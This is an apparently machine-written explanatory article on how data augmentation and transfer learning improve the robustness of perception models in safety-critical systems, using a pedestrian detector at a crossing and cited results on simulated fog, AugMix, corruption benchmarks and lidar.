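# Data augmentation and transfer learning for robust perception in safety-critical systems

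## What are data augmentation and transfer learning, and why does safety-critical perception use them?

Data augmentation and transfer learning are used to train machine-learning models when suitable data are scarce. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data developers already have, and transfer learning means building on a model already trained for another task. Both are routine in computer vision. They matter especially in safety-critical systems, where an error can injure people, because developers often have the fewest examples of the situations in which a car's camera or a medical scanner most needs to work.

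A perception component is the learned part of such a system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian here". Engineers rely on learning for this task because nobody can write rules that cover every way a pedestrian may look in an image, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out. The component is usually a deep neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. In supervised training, developers collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is, say, a camera image and yᵢ is its label, such as a box that a person has drawn around each pedestrian. The network computes a probability for each possible output given the input, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights w in small steps to reduce the loss

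L(w) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w),

which is large whenever the network gives the correct label a low probability. The result is a set of correlations between pixels and labels. Nothing in the procedure limits them to the correlations that a person would consider relevant.

Developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to determine the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set to estimate how the finished model performs on data that played no part in building it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) warns that software engineers use "validation" to mean an independent check that a system meets its users' needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the three sets should be separate and independent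 in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue was published in March 2024. Independence can be hard to achieve. For example, consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a frame-by-frame split can put near-copies of training images into the test set. Willers and colleagues also describe teams that keep training until the model reaches its goal on the test set. This effectively optimises the model on the test set, so the final score overstates how well the model performs.

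### A detector of pedestrians at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car, called Ego, approaching a pedestrian crossing in a town. The vehicle's safety requirement is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." A camera above the rear-view mirror delivers 30 images per second, and the perception component draws a box around each pedestrian it finds.

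The requirements on the detector were derived from the vehicle requirement. When Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it. In a video sequence, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, and it must place each one within 50 centimetres of the true position. A car at 60 km/h needs 50 metres to stop comfortably on a damp road. This figure is cautious, because steady braking at the assumed rate of 20 km/h per second would take about 25 metres. Two more requirements concern robustness. The detector must perform as required in every situation that Ego may meet within its operational design domain, and also when other components fail in defined ways, such as when the lens is scratched.

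The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For Ego, these are UK roads in daylight and variable weather. Outside these conditions, the car hands over to a human driver or enters a fail-safe mode, so the detector doesn't have to work at night, but it does have to work in fog. EASA describes an ODD using parameters, each with a range and a distribution, which allows rare situations to be defined precisely. An edge case is rare on one parameter, as dense fog might be for Ego. A corner case is rare on at least two, such as a child running across the road in dense fog.

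### Why the data run short

Gauerhof and colleagues trained an experimental detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos, and then checked the videos against their own requirements. The recordings came from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. They included no British crossings, and therefore no pelican crossings, a signal-controlled type used in the UK. They also included no fog, running pedestrians or people with umbrellas. In most images the pedestrians were very close to the car, so the images were of little help for a decision made at 50 metres.

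The test results were weak in the same place. The measure was the log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image. For unobstructed pedestrians, it was 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall and less than 8% for those between 100 and 400 pixels. Distant people appear small, so the detector did worst where detection matters most for braking. Small figures are harder to detect in any case, so the shortage of data does not fully explain the result. These percentages also do not test the one-frame-in-five rule, because the software pipeline needed to evaluate it was not yet available.

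More driving would fill some of the gaps, as Gauerhof and colleagues suggest for British crossings. But someone must label every new image by hand, and Willers and colleagues describe good labelled data as expensive and therefore rare. Rare events are a worse problem, because there are so many different ones that a fleet would need a practically impossible number of driving hours to record them by chance. Some, such as a child running in front of a car in fog, are too dangerous to stage. Sensor faults raise a similar difficulty, and Ashmore and colleagues expect developers to turn to artificial examples of them for reasons of cost, practicality and safety.

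### Distribution shift and three kinds of robustness

The gaps in JAAD matter partly because a network trained on clear days in one country can't be relied on in fog in another. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels in training differs from the one in operation. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on sunny images that performs poorly in rain. This is a covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes. In a semantic shift, objects of a new class appear. Time alone can also cause a shift, since new vehicles with unfamiliar shapes keep arriving on the roads.

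Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs differ from the training data. EASA defines it broadly, as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. That is a sensible goal, but no single experiment can measure it. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies how the inputs differ from the training data.

One kind of robustness is robustness to corruptions, which are degradations of the input, such as noise, blur, fog and glare, that nobody designed to fool the model. Researchers usually test it by adding artificial corruptions to clean images at increasing levels of severity. Newer detectors still lose accuracy under these conditions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) includes such a test of four detectors, three from the widely used YOLO family plus RT-DETR, on a standard collection of photographs. The accuracy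 of all four fell steadily as severity rose.

Robustness to natural shifts means performing well in new places, with new cameras and in new seasons. These shifts can occur even when the image is perfectly sharp. For example, pelican crossings are a natural shift for a detector trained on crossings in Eastern Europe, and filtering the training images will not easily reproduce that shift.

Robustness to adversarial inputs concerns changes that an attacker chooses to cause an error. These can be changes to pixel values too small for a person to notice. They can also be physical, such as EASA's example of images projected onto a runway that lead a landing aid to report an object there. For road vehicles, Willers and colleagues worry most about adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in the street, because the attacker does not need to break into the car's computer.

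A safety engineer draws different boundaries, based on cause. Ashmore and colleagues assign a fly on the lens to the operational domain, which covers the inputs to expect in normal use. They assign a cracked lens to the failure domain, which covers the inputs that arise when another part of the system has failed. Both corrupt the image, so a test with artificial blur could apply to either of the two robustness requirements for Ego, depending on what the blur is meant to represent.

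Improving one kind of robustness may not improve another, and may even reduce it. Adversarial training, a standard defence against attacks, trains a model on inputs perturbed to fool it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed by theory and experiment that it can make a model depend more on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but are not part of the object. Suppose that nearly all pedestrians in Ego's training images stand on zebra stripes. A detector that relies on the stripes will perform worse when that correlation changes, such as at a crossing without them. In their analysis, adversarial training increased this kind of reliance when it limited the total size of the perturbation across pixels (the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms). When it limited only the largest change to any one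 pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), reliance increased only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the real ones. The trade-off does not always occur, however. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports regimes in which adversarial perturbations improved robustness to distribution shift.

Evidence on object detectors supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares the worst accuracy of 61 detectors under attack with their worst accuracy under artificial corruptions, and found no correlation between the two. Accuracy on clean images did correlate strongly with accuracy on corrupted ones. However, every detector's worst-case scores were so low that, according to the paper, they hardly allow conclusions about the missing correlation, and the detection tests did not include natural shifts. The comparison still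 rules out treating a good result on one test as a substitute for the other.

### The two techniques

Data augmentation is training on altered copies of existing data, with labels kept or adjusted to match. Ashmore and colleagues call it a one-to-many mapping, since one recorded sample yields several new ones. Developers who mirror an image of a crossing must also mirror the pedestrian's box, but they can leave the box unchanged when they darken the image or add fog. For the gaps in JAAD, Gauerhof and colleagues suggest masking parts of pedestrians to imitate partly hidden ones, and using generative networks to change the weather in a scene. These methods provide labelled examples with almost no extra labelling work and without putting anyone in the road. However, they can only cover differences that the developers have thought of or that their software can produce. Gauerhof and colleagues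 also caution that synthesised images of missing crossing types must come very close to real ones.

Transfer learning is building a model for one task from a model already trained on another, called the pretrained model. The pretrained model's data and task are upstream, and those of the new system are downstream. In an image network, the early and middle layers compute general features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. These layers form the backbone, and a smaller, task-specific part, the head, turns their features into an answer. A developer of the crossing detector could take a backbone trained on millions of everyday photographs, attach a new head that outputs pedestrian boxes, and train the head on street scenes. Often the developer also continues to train some or all of the backbone's weights on those scenes, which is called fine-tuning. Training a complex model from scratch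 can take weeks on many processors, so reusing a backbone saves considerable time and computation. The backbone has also been trained on far more varied images than a car maker is likely to label. However, Ashmore and colleagues warn that transfer learning can carry faults from the old model into the new one, and they list ensuring that existing models are free from faults as an open problem. The finished detector may thus show inherited behaviour, which comes from the pretrained model and is not specified by any downstream requirement.

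### What a developer has to show

In an ordinary application, a better test score is reason enough to use either technique. A safety-critical system also needs a safety argument, which is structured reasoning that links evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The argument and its evidence form the safety case, which others can examine and dispute. For Ego, the argument starts with what the vehicle must do and derives what the data must contain. The car must stop for a pedestrian, so the detector must find pedestrians at 50 metres in all conditions within the ODD, and the data must therefore include a sufficient range of those conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote fourteen data requirements this way and concluded that a public data set such as JAAD could not satisfy them. They noted that ISO 26262, the established automotive safety standard, did not consider learned models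 at the time. Guidance that now does includes AMLAS, a method from the University of York, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, and EASA's concept paper.

A safety engineer therefore needs to know whether a training technique improved the model and what its use proves. Suppose that Ego's developers add artificial fog to their training images. They can test whether this helped by training one detector with the fog and one without, then comparing the miss rates on real foggy images that neither has seen. It is harder to settle what the added fog proves. A record that the developers applied it shows that they addressed a known gap, but not whether the detector will find a pedestrian 50 metres away on a foggy British road. If the test images contain fog from the same software, the detector may score well mainly because it was trained on that software's fog. Willers and colleagues raise a further problem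 with adding rare scenes to the test set by hand. The statistical reasoning used to infer performance on the road from a test score assumes that the test images, the training images and the scenes on the road are independent samples from one distribution, and hand-picked scenes break that assumption.

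## How does data augmentation make a perception model more robust?

Data augmentation changes what the training algorithm minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average, over the n training examples, of the loss ℓ(x, y; w) = −log p(y | x; w):

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w).

Now let g be a transformation, such as a mirror flip or a layer of fog, and let Q be the probability distribution from which the developers draw it. Training with augmentation minimises

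R_aug(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{g∼Q} [ ℓ(g·xᵢ, g·yᵢ; w) ],

where g·x is the altered image, g·y is the label adjusted to match, and E is the average over draws of g. No one computes this average in full. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe the usual shortcut. At each step the algorithm picks a small batch of images, draws a fresh random transformation for each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch. Each adjustment is correct on average, so over many steps the algorithm minimises R_aug.

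The new objective rewards invariance. If darkening an image leaves its label unchanged, the loss is low only when the network labels both the original and the darkened versions correctly, so training favours weights that ignore brightness. When the label moves with the image, as a box around a pedestrian does, the objective favours a network whose output moves in the same way (equivariance). The objective encourages invariance or equivariance only for the transformations in Q.

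Chen and colleagues prove that augmentation helps if the transformation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as when a mirrored street scene is just as likely as the original. The trained model then depends less on which images the developers happened to collect. In a small experiment on a ten-class image set, flips and crops raised accuracy, especially when only half the training data was available. If the condition holds only roughly, averaging over the altered copies also introduces a bias, and augmentation can do harm. The copies also don't count as new data, since ten foggy versions of one video frame all show the same pedestrian. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) points out that altered versions of one sample depend on each other, which breaks an assumption behind the standard guarantees about performance on unseen data.

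Adding fog does not meet the condition, because a set of clear-day images contains no foggy streets. Developers who add it use the same formula for a different purpose, to bring the training data closer to the conditions in the ODD. The benefit then depends on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog. In both uses, the adjusted label must still be true of the altered image. Many augmentations do not meet this requirement, which is called label preservation.

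### Flips, rotations and other geometric changes

Geometric augmentation moves pixels, so the bounding boxes have to move with them. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a pedestrian's box might run from x = 300 to x = 380. A horizontal flip sends a point at x to 1920 − x, so the old right edge becomes the new left edge, at 1540, and the old left edge becomes the new right edge, at 1620. If a programmer mirrors only the left edge and still treats it as the left edge, the box will start at 1620, which is 80 pixels too far right. Training will still run without an error message, but on boxes that miss the pedestrians.

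A correct flip does not harm the crossing detector and may help it. The JAAD videos come from countries that drive on the right, so the flipped videos show traffic on the left, as in Britain, although any lettering is reversed.

Flipping an image of a "turn left" sign horizontally makes its label wrong, because the mirrored arrow points right. Changing the label to "turn right" fixes this case, but many signs have no mirrored counterpart. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of traffic-sign recognition, added horizontally and vertically flipped signs to its training data, and average accuracy fell by more than 6.5%. The flips made the model confuse "no stopping" with "no parking" more often, because one of those signs is symmetric and the other is not. Rotation can also make labels wrong. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes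 rotations of up to 30 degrees as helpful for most classification tasks, but large rotations can turn a 6 into a 9.

The error persists in recent work, partly because labels now take more forms than boxes and classes. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a model to find the edited part of an image from a written instruction. Its original procedure flipped the images without changing the instructions, so "left" could refer to the wrong side in about 2.9% of training samples. The corrected procedure skips the flip whenever an instruction names a side.

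When the label is a driving command, developers must transform it along with the image. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) reverses the sign of the steering angle whenever it flips the view from the centre camera. In *DriveSuprim*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate a car that has turned by a random angle. They join the images from three neighbouring cameras, crop a shifted window from the result, and rotate the recorded path by the opposite angle. They did this because only 8% of the paths in their driving data set involved turns of more than 30 degrees.

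### Changes of colour, masking and mixing

Photometric augmentation changes brightness, contrast or colour and leaves every bounding box in place. It suits lighting differences such as low sun or an overcast sky. It fails when colour determines the class. For example, when *TigAug* (2025), a tool that produces test images for traffic-light detectors, turns a red light green, it has to change the label too, and it turns the lamp upside down so that the red bulb stays at the top.

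Cutout covers a random patch of the image, much as a parked car might hide part of a pedestrian. If the patch covers a distant pedestrian completely, the labels still include a bounding box where no one is visible. CutMix fills the patch with part of another image. Mixup blends two whole images, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion. The blended images do not look like real camera images, but are meant to make the model's output change smoothly between training examples. A blend can also resemble some other class, a problem known as manifold intrusion.

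### Adding fog to a clear image

Simulated weather follows physical formulas. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model of daytime fog, which for each pixel gives

I′ = I·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here, I is the clear pixel value, L is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance from the camera to the object in metres, and β sets the density of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, so visibility is 2.996/β.

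At β = 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, t = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, so about 22% of the original contrast remains. At 150 metres, t = exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.01, so about 1% remains. Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a pixel value of 60, the wall just behind has 140, and the fog has 220, on a scale from 0 to 255. At 50 metres, the fog changes the coat to 184 and the wall to 202, which a detector can still tell apart. At 150 metres, they become 218 and 219, a difference that ordinary sensor noise would hide.

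The label is still "pedestrian" in both cases. At 150 metres the pedestrian may no longer be visible, and the network can then reduce its loss only by reporting a pedestrian that the image doesn't show. It might do so by relying on a spurious feature such as the stripes of the crossing. A developer can avoid this by excluding boxes from the loss when t falls below a chosen limit. Ego's detector has to work at 50 metres, so the limit also shows how dense the fog can get before a camera cannot meet that requirement.

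The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of stereo images taken in German and neighbouring cities (the Cityscapes data set), filled the gaps, and smoothed the resulting map of t. They kept the original labels. They then fine-tuned a network that assigns a class to every pixel, already trained on 2,975 clear images, on 498 images with synthetic fog at β = 0.01, a visibility of about 300 metres. On 101 photographs of real fog, its mean intersection over union (mean IoU) rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. Mean IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

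That gain is real but modest, and it came from very few images. It also depended on how the fog was simulated. The score was 36.2% with a cruder way of filling gaps in the distance map. With fog twice as dense, it was 36.1%, probably because most of the test photographs showed light or medium fog. *SynFog* (2024) notes that faulty distance maps leave holes and breaks in this type of synthetic fog. It instead renders entire artificial scenes, where the distances are known exactly, and chooses β from official visibility classes.

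### Generated images and altered lidar scans

Generative networks can change the weather in an image without an explicit formula. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) traces the development from image-translation networks such as CycleGAN, which redraw a clear photograph in the style of a rainy one, to diffusion models, which generate degraded driving scenes from a text prompt. These images can include wet roads and reflections, which the fog formula omits. However, a generative network may also move a pedestrian slightly or remove one, which the fog formula cannot do, so the developer has to check the original bounding boxes against the new images.

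A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. Fog, rain and snow weaken some pulses until no echo returns, and they shift the measured positions of other points. Developers imitate these effects by deleting points at random and moving the remaining ones slightly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, varied the strength of these changes. They trained a network on clear-weather scans to classify every point, and tested it on real scans from fog, rain and snow. Mean IoU in bad weather was 31.4% without augmentation, 38.0% with moderate augmentation and 37.1% with heavy augmentation. On clear scans, it fell from 62.7% without augmentation to 59.7% with moderate augmentation and 55.5% with heavy augmentation.

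Li and colleagues attribute the losses to labels that no longer fit the altered scans. A car that has lost most of its points may look like a bush but is still labelled "car". To correct this, they record which classes the network typically confuses on clean scans, then look for regions of the altered scans where its errors do not fit that pattern. In those regions, they replace the original label with a softer target. With augmentation strengths drawn at random from the full range, this method raised the bad-weather score from 38.7% to 41.3% and the clear-weather score from 60.4% to 62.5%.

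The average over all classes obscures the result for people, the class that matters most at a crossing. The full method scored 45.3% for people, slightly below the 45.8% of the network trained without any augmentation. LiDARWeather, an earlier augmentation method in the same comparison, scored 55.4% for people despite a lower average over all classes.

### Adversarial training as worst-case augmentation

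Every method so far averages over random changes. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum:

R_adv(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; w).

For each image, adversarial training searches for the small change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most, and trains on the result. Keeping the original label is easy to justify, since a small enough ε leaves a pedestrian in the image plainly visible. However, the search has to be repeated throughout training, and *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this increases training time by about a factor of ten. It also reports that adversarial training makes networks much less accurate on ordinary images. Averaged over four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 17.3% with adversarial training and 5.4% without.

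### Measuring robustness to corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a common test for comparing such methods. It takes the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather or lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of every image. The fog is a random cloud pattern applied without regard to distance, so it hides near and far objects alike.

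Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark scores a model relative to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(c, s) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 70 means that the model's error is on average 70% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 70% of the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

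*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) applies mCE to lidar, using eight types of corruption and a lidar network in place of AlexNet. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) adapted the original corruptions to driving video and added effects such as glare and drops on the lens. That dataset has only ten source clips and no pedestrian boxes, so it cannot yet be used to measure the miss rate of a detector like Ego's. mCE gives every corruption equal weight, although a car on British roads will encounter rain far more often than frosted glass.

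### AugMix

AugMix combines random alterations with a second term in the loss. Long sequences of alterations provide variety but soon make an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues therefore keep the sequences short and blend their results:

1. Draw between one and three simple operations, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels, each at a random strength, and apply them in sequence to the original image x.
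2. Do this three times, starting from x each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one. Call the average x_aug.
4. Blend it with the original: x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug, where m is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to obtain a second, different mixture of the same image.

The network then makes three predictions, p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two mixtures. The loss is

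−log p₀(y) + λ·JS(p₀; p₁; p₂),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the three predictions,

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], and KL(p‖M) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/M(y)).

AugMix's consistency term is zero when the network makes the same prediction for the original image and its two augmented mixtures, and it grows as the predictions diverge. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on all three images, the term is zero. If it gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the term is about 0.14, so training brings the three predictions closer together. AugMix compares only the prediction for the unaltered image with the label. It still relies on the mixtures showing the same thing as the original, but it does not train the network to be fully confident in the label on a badly degraded mixture.

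Because models should not be trained on the test corruptions, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, brightness and contrast. On a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, AugMix reduced the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. For fog alone, the corruption error fell from 75 to 67. These were leading results in 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. Scores are also hard to compare between papers, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error.

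Comparisons on the smaller CIFAR-10 images help explain the gain. Averaged over four networks, the error on corrupted images was 29.0% with standard training, 30.2% with Cutout, 30.3% with CutMix, 27.2% with adversarial training, 23.5% with Mixup and 12.5% with AugMix. Cutout's masking and CutMix's pasting therefore gave no protection against these corruptions, although both had reduced the error on clean images in earlier work. The parts of AugMix were also tested separately on one of the networks. Most of the improvement came from the variety that random sequences of operations provide, which alone reduced the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the consistency term reduced it to 14.7%, adding blending instead reduced it to 13.1%, and adding both reduced it to 11.2%.

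AugMix was designed for classifiers, which assign one label to the whole image. Blending a detector's training image with a shifted copy would produce two faint pedestrians but only one labeled box. A developer of the crossing detector would have to drop the operations that move objects or use much smaller shifts.

### Pairing clean and corrupted lidar scans

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, also relies on pairs, but uses them to decide the order of training. Han, Shen and colleagues wanted a detector that tolerates corrupted scans, runs faster and uses less memory. They pair each clean training scan with one corrupted copy, made with one of six alterations: removing points, adding points, moving points slightly, scattering clutter, simulating rain, or simulating snow. Every alteration is at level 4 on a five-level severity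 scale. The copy keeps the original boxes and stays the same throughout training, so a single fixed sample per scan replaces the average over transformations in R_aug.

Seven existing detectors then process both scans, and the method merges their detections. It matches the boxes found in the clean scan with those found in the corrupted one, and calculates a sensitivity score

u = Δ_score + Δ_box + 0.5·Δ_miss.

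Δ_score is the average change in confidence over the matched boxes, Δ_box is one minus their average overlap as seen from above, and Δ_miss is the share of detections without a match. If the detectors find four pedestrians in the clean scan and three of them in the corrupted one, with an average confidence change of 0.2 and an average overlap of 0.8, then u = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525. If the corruption wipes out every detection, there are no matched boxes, the first two terms are zero by definition, and u is only 0.5. The formula therefore ranks a scan in which the detectors lose all four pedestrians as slightly less sensitive than one in which they lose only one.

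In every pass, the training algorithm goes through all the scans, clean and corrupted, from the lowest score to the highest. This order is meant to teach the network stable shapes before it trains on the scans that corruption damages most. To save computation, Han and colleagues also make the network narrower and reduce the number of points or grid cells it processes.

The tests covered two driving data sets (KITTI and ONCE), two detectors (PointRCNN and SECOND) and three classes of object. Average precision (AP) summarises, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. On corrupted scans, the method raised AP by an average of 4.03 points across the twelve combinations of data set, detector and class. Average processing time fell by 14.4% and peak memory by 38.0%.

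Cars account for much of the gain, at about 6.6 points on average, while pedestrians gained about 1.2. The individual pedestrian results vary widely:

| Detector and data set | Clean scans, original | Clean scans, new method | Corrupted scans, original | Corrupted scans, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, KITTI | 54.81 | 57.36 | 43.86 | 46.26 |
| SECOND, KITTI | 51.15 | 45.01 | 36.89 | 37.70 |
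| PointRCNN, ONCE | 4.95 | 3.98 | 4.19 | 3.87 |
| SECOND, ONCE | 27.64 | 28.92 | 16.64 | 18.46 |

With SECOND on KITTI, the developers would lose more than six points in clear conditions to gain less than one in corrupted ones. For a car that drives mostly in clear weather, that could easily mean more missed pedestrians overall. The gain can also depend on distance. PointRCNN's result for cars on corrupted ONCE scans improved by 14.97 points within 30 metres but by only 0.02 points beyond 50 metres. Distant objects return few lidar points, and changing the training order cannot restore the missing ones.

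Han and colleagues achieved almost the same robustness with a simpler procedure, retraining the full-size detectors on the same mixture of clean and corrupted scans without the special order. For cars on corrupted KITTI scans, PointRCNN scored 64.73 and SECOND scored 67.84 with this procedure, compared with 64.35 and 67.10 with the complete method. The special order seems to help when the network keeps its full size, raising PointRCNN's score from 64.86 with random order to 67.12, but making the network smaller then removed that gain. A developer with spare computing power could therefore start with plain augmentation and treat the ordering as a refinement that still needs independent confirmation.

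The same software produced the training scans and the corrupted test scans, using the same six alterations at the same severity. The gains therefore show robustness to those alterations, and Han and colleagues say that performance in real bad weather has not been tested.

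## Does the gain carry over to conditions that were not in the augmentation?

Augmentation gives its largest measured gains on test conditions that resemble the alterations used in training. On other conditions the gain is smaller, and sometimes augmentation makes performance worse. This matters for Ego because its developers cannot simulate everything in the ODD. The basic experiments were run between 2018 and 2021 on networks that are now old, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. Their designs are still useful because a developer can repeat them on a current detector.

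### One distortion in training, another in the test

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of a ResNet-50 on photographs of 16 everyday classes, such as cars, dogs and bottles. They trained each copy on one type of image, such as blurred, rotated or low-contrast photographs, then tested it on all the types. The distortions included two forms of noise: uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

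Each network beat human observers, who saw every image for a fifth of a second, on the distortion it was trained on. On the other distortions, it did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs in a few cases and worse in others. A network trained on one of the two types of noise scored close to chance on the other, even though the two look much alike to a person.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out only one type of noise. The networks did well on all eight but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%. Training on more kinds of distortion was therefore not enough by itself to make the gain carry over to the missing one.

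Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and got a much better result for noise. Training on every corruption except shot noise, the grain that a camera produces in low light, raised accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 93.4%. The training data contained other kinds of noise, which probably explains much of the gain. For fog, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.6%, even though fog reduces contrast and the training data included images with reduced contrast.

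### Why noise augmentation can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues explain such differences by spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies to edges and fine texture. For a corruption C, they subtract the clean image x from the corrupted image C(x) and measure how much of the difference lies at each frequency. Noise has a larger high-frequency part than natural images do, while fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

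A network trained with added noise learns to ignore fine detail and to depend more on broad patterns of light and dark. That helps when noise has spoiled the detail, but fog alters the broad patterns. The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, fit this account:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
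| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise augmentation raised the average score by more than five points but lowered the score in fog by 18 points. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported that noise augmentation and adversarial training both do badly in severe fog and at low contrast. AutoAugment avoided the loss. It uses a varied mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations so that the model would not train on the test corruptions.

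Whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness also depends on the summary score. It raised average accuracy, but its mean corruption error was 108, worse than the ordinarily trained network's reference value of 100. This score measures error relative to that network, so the rise in fog error from about 10% to 27% weighs heavily.

Yin and colleagues tested their explanation by filtering high frequencies out of the network's input. As they expected, accuracy rose on noise and fell in fog. They also trained on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting that it might help. Instead, accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest, which went against a simple version of the theory. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in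 the low frequencies.

If Ego's developers add noise to imitate a grainy sensor, they should measure the miss rate in fog again afterwards, because they can't assume that it stayed the same. Any loss may differ from the 18 points on CIFAR-10-C, where the photographs were tiny and the fog was an artificial haze.

### Corruptions chosen to be unlike the augmentations

To keep the test fair, researchers usually remove the test corruptions from the training operations, as the AugMix developers did. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. AugMix-style training contains no blur, but it overlays shifted copies of an image, producing an effect that looks like motion blur. In their experiment, networks trained with such geometric operations did much better on motion blur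 than an ordinary network, while networks trained with colour operations did not improve.

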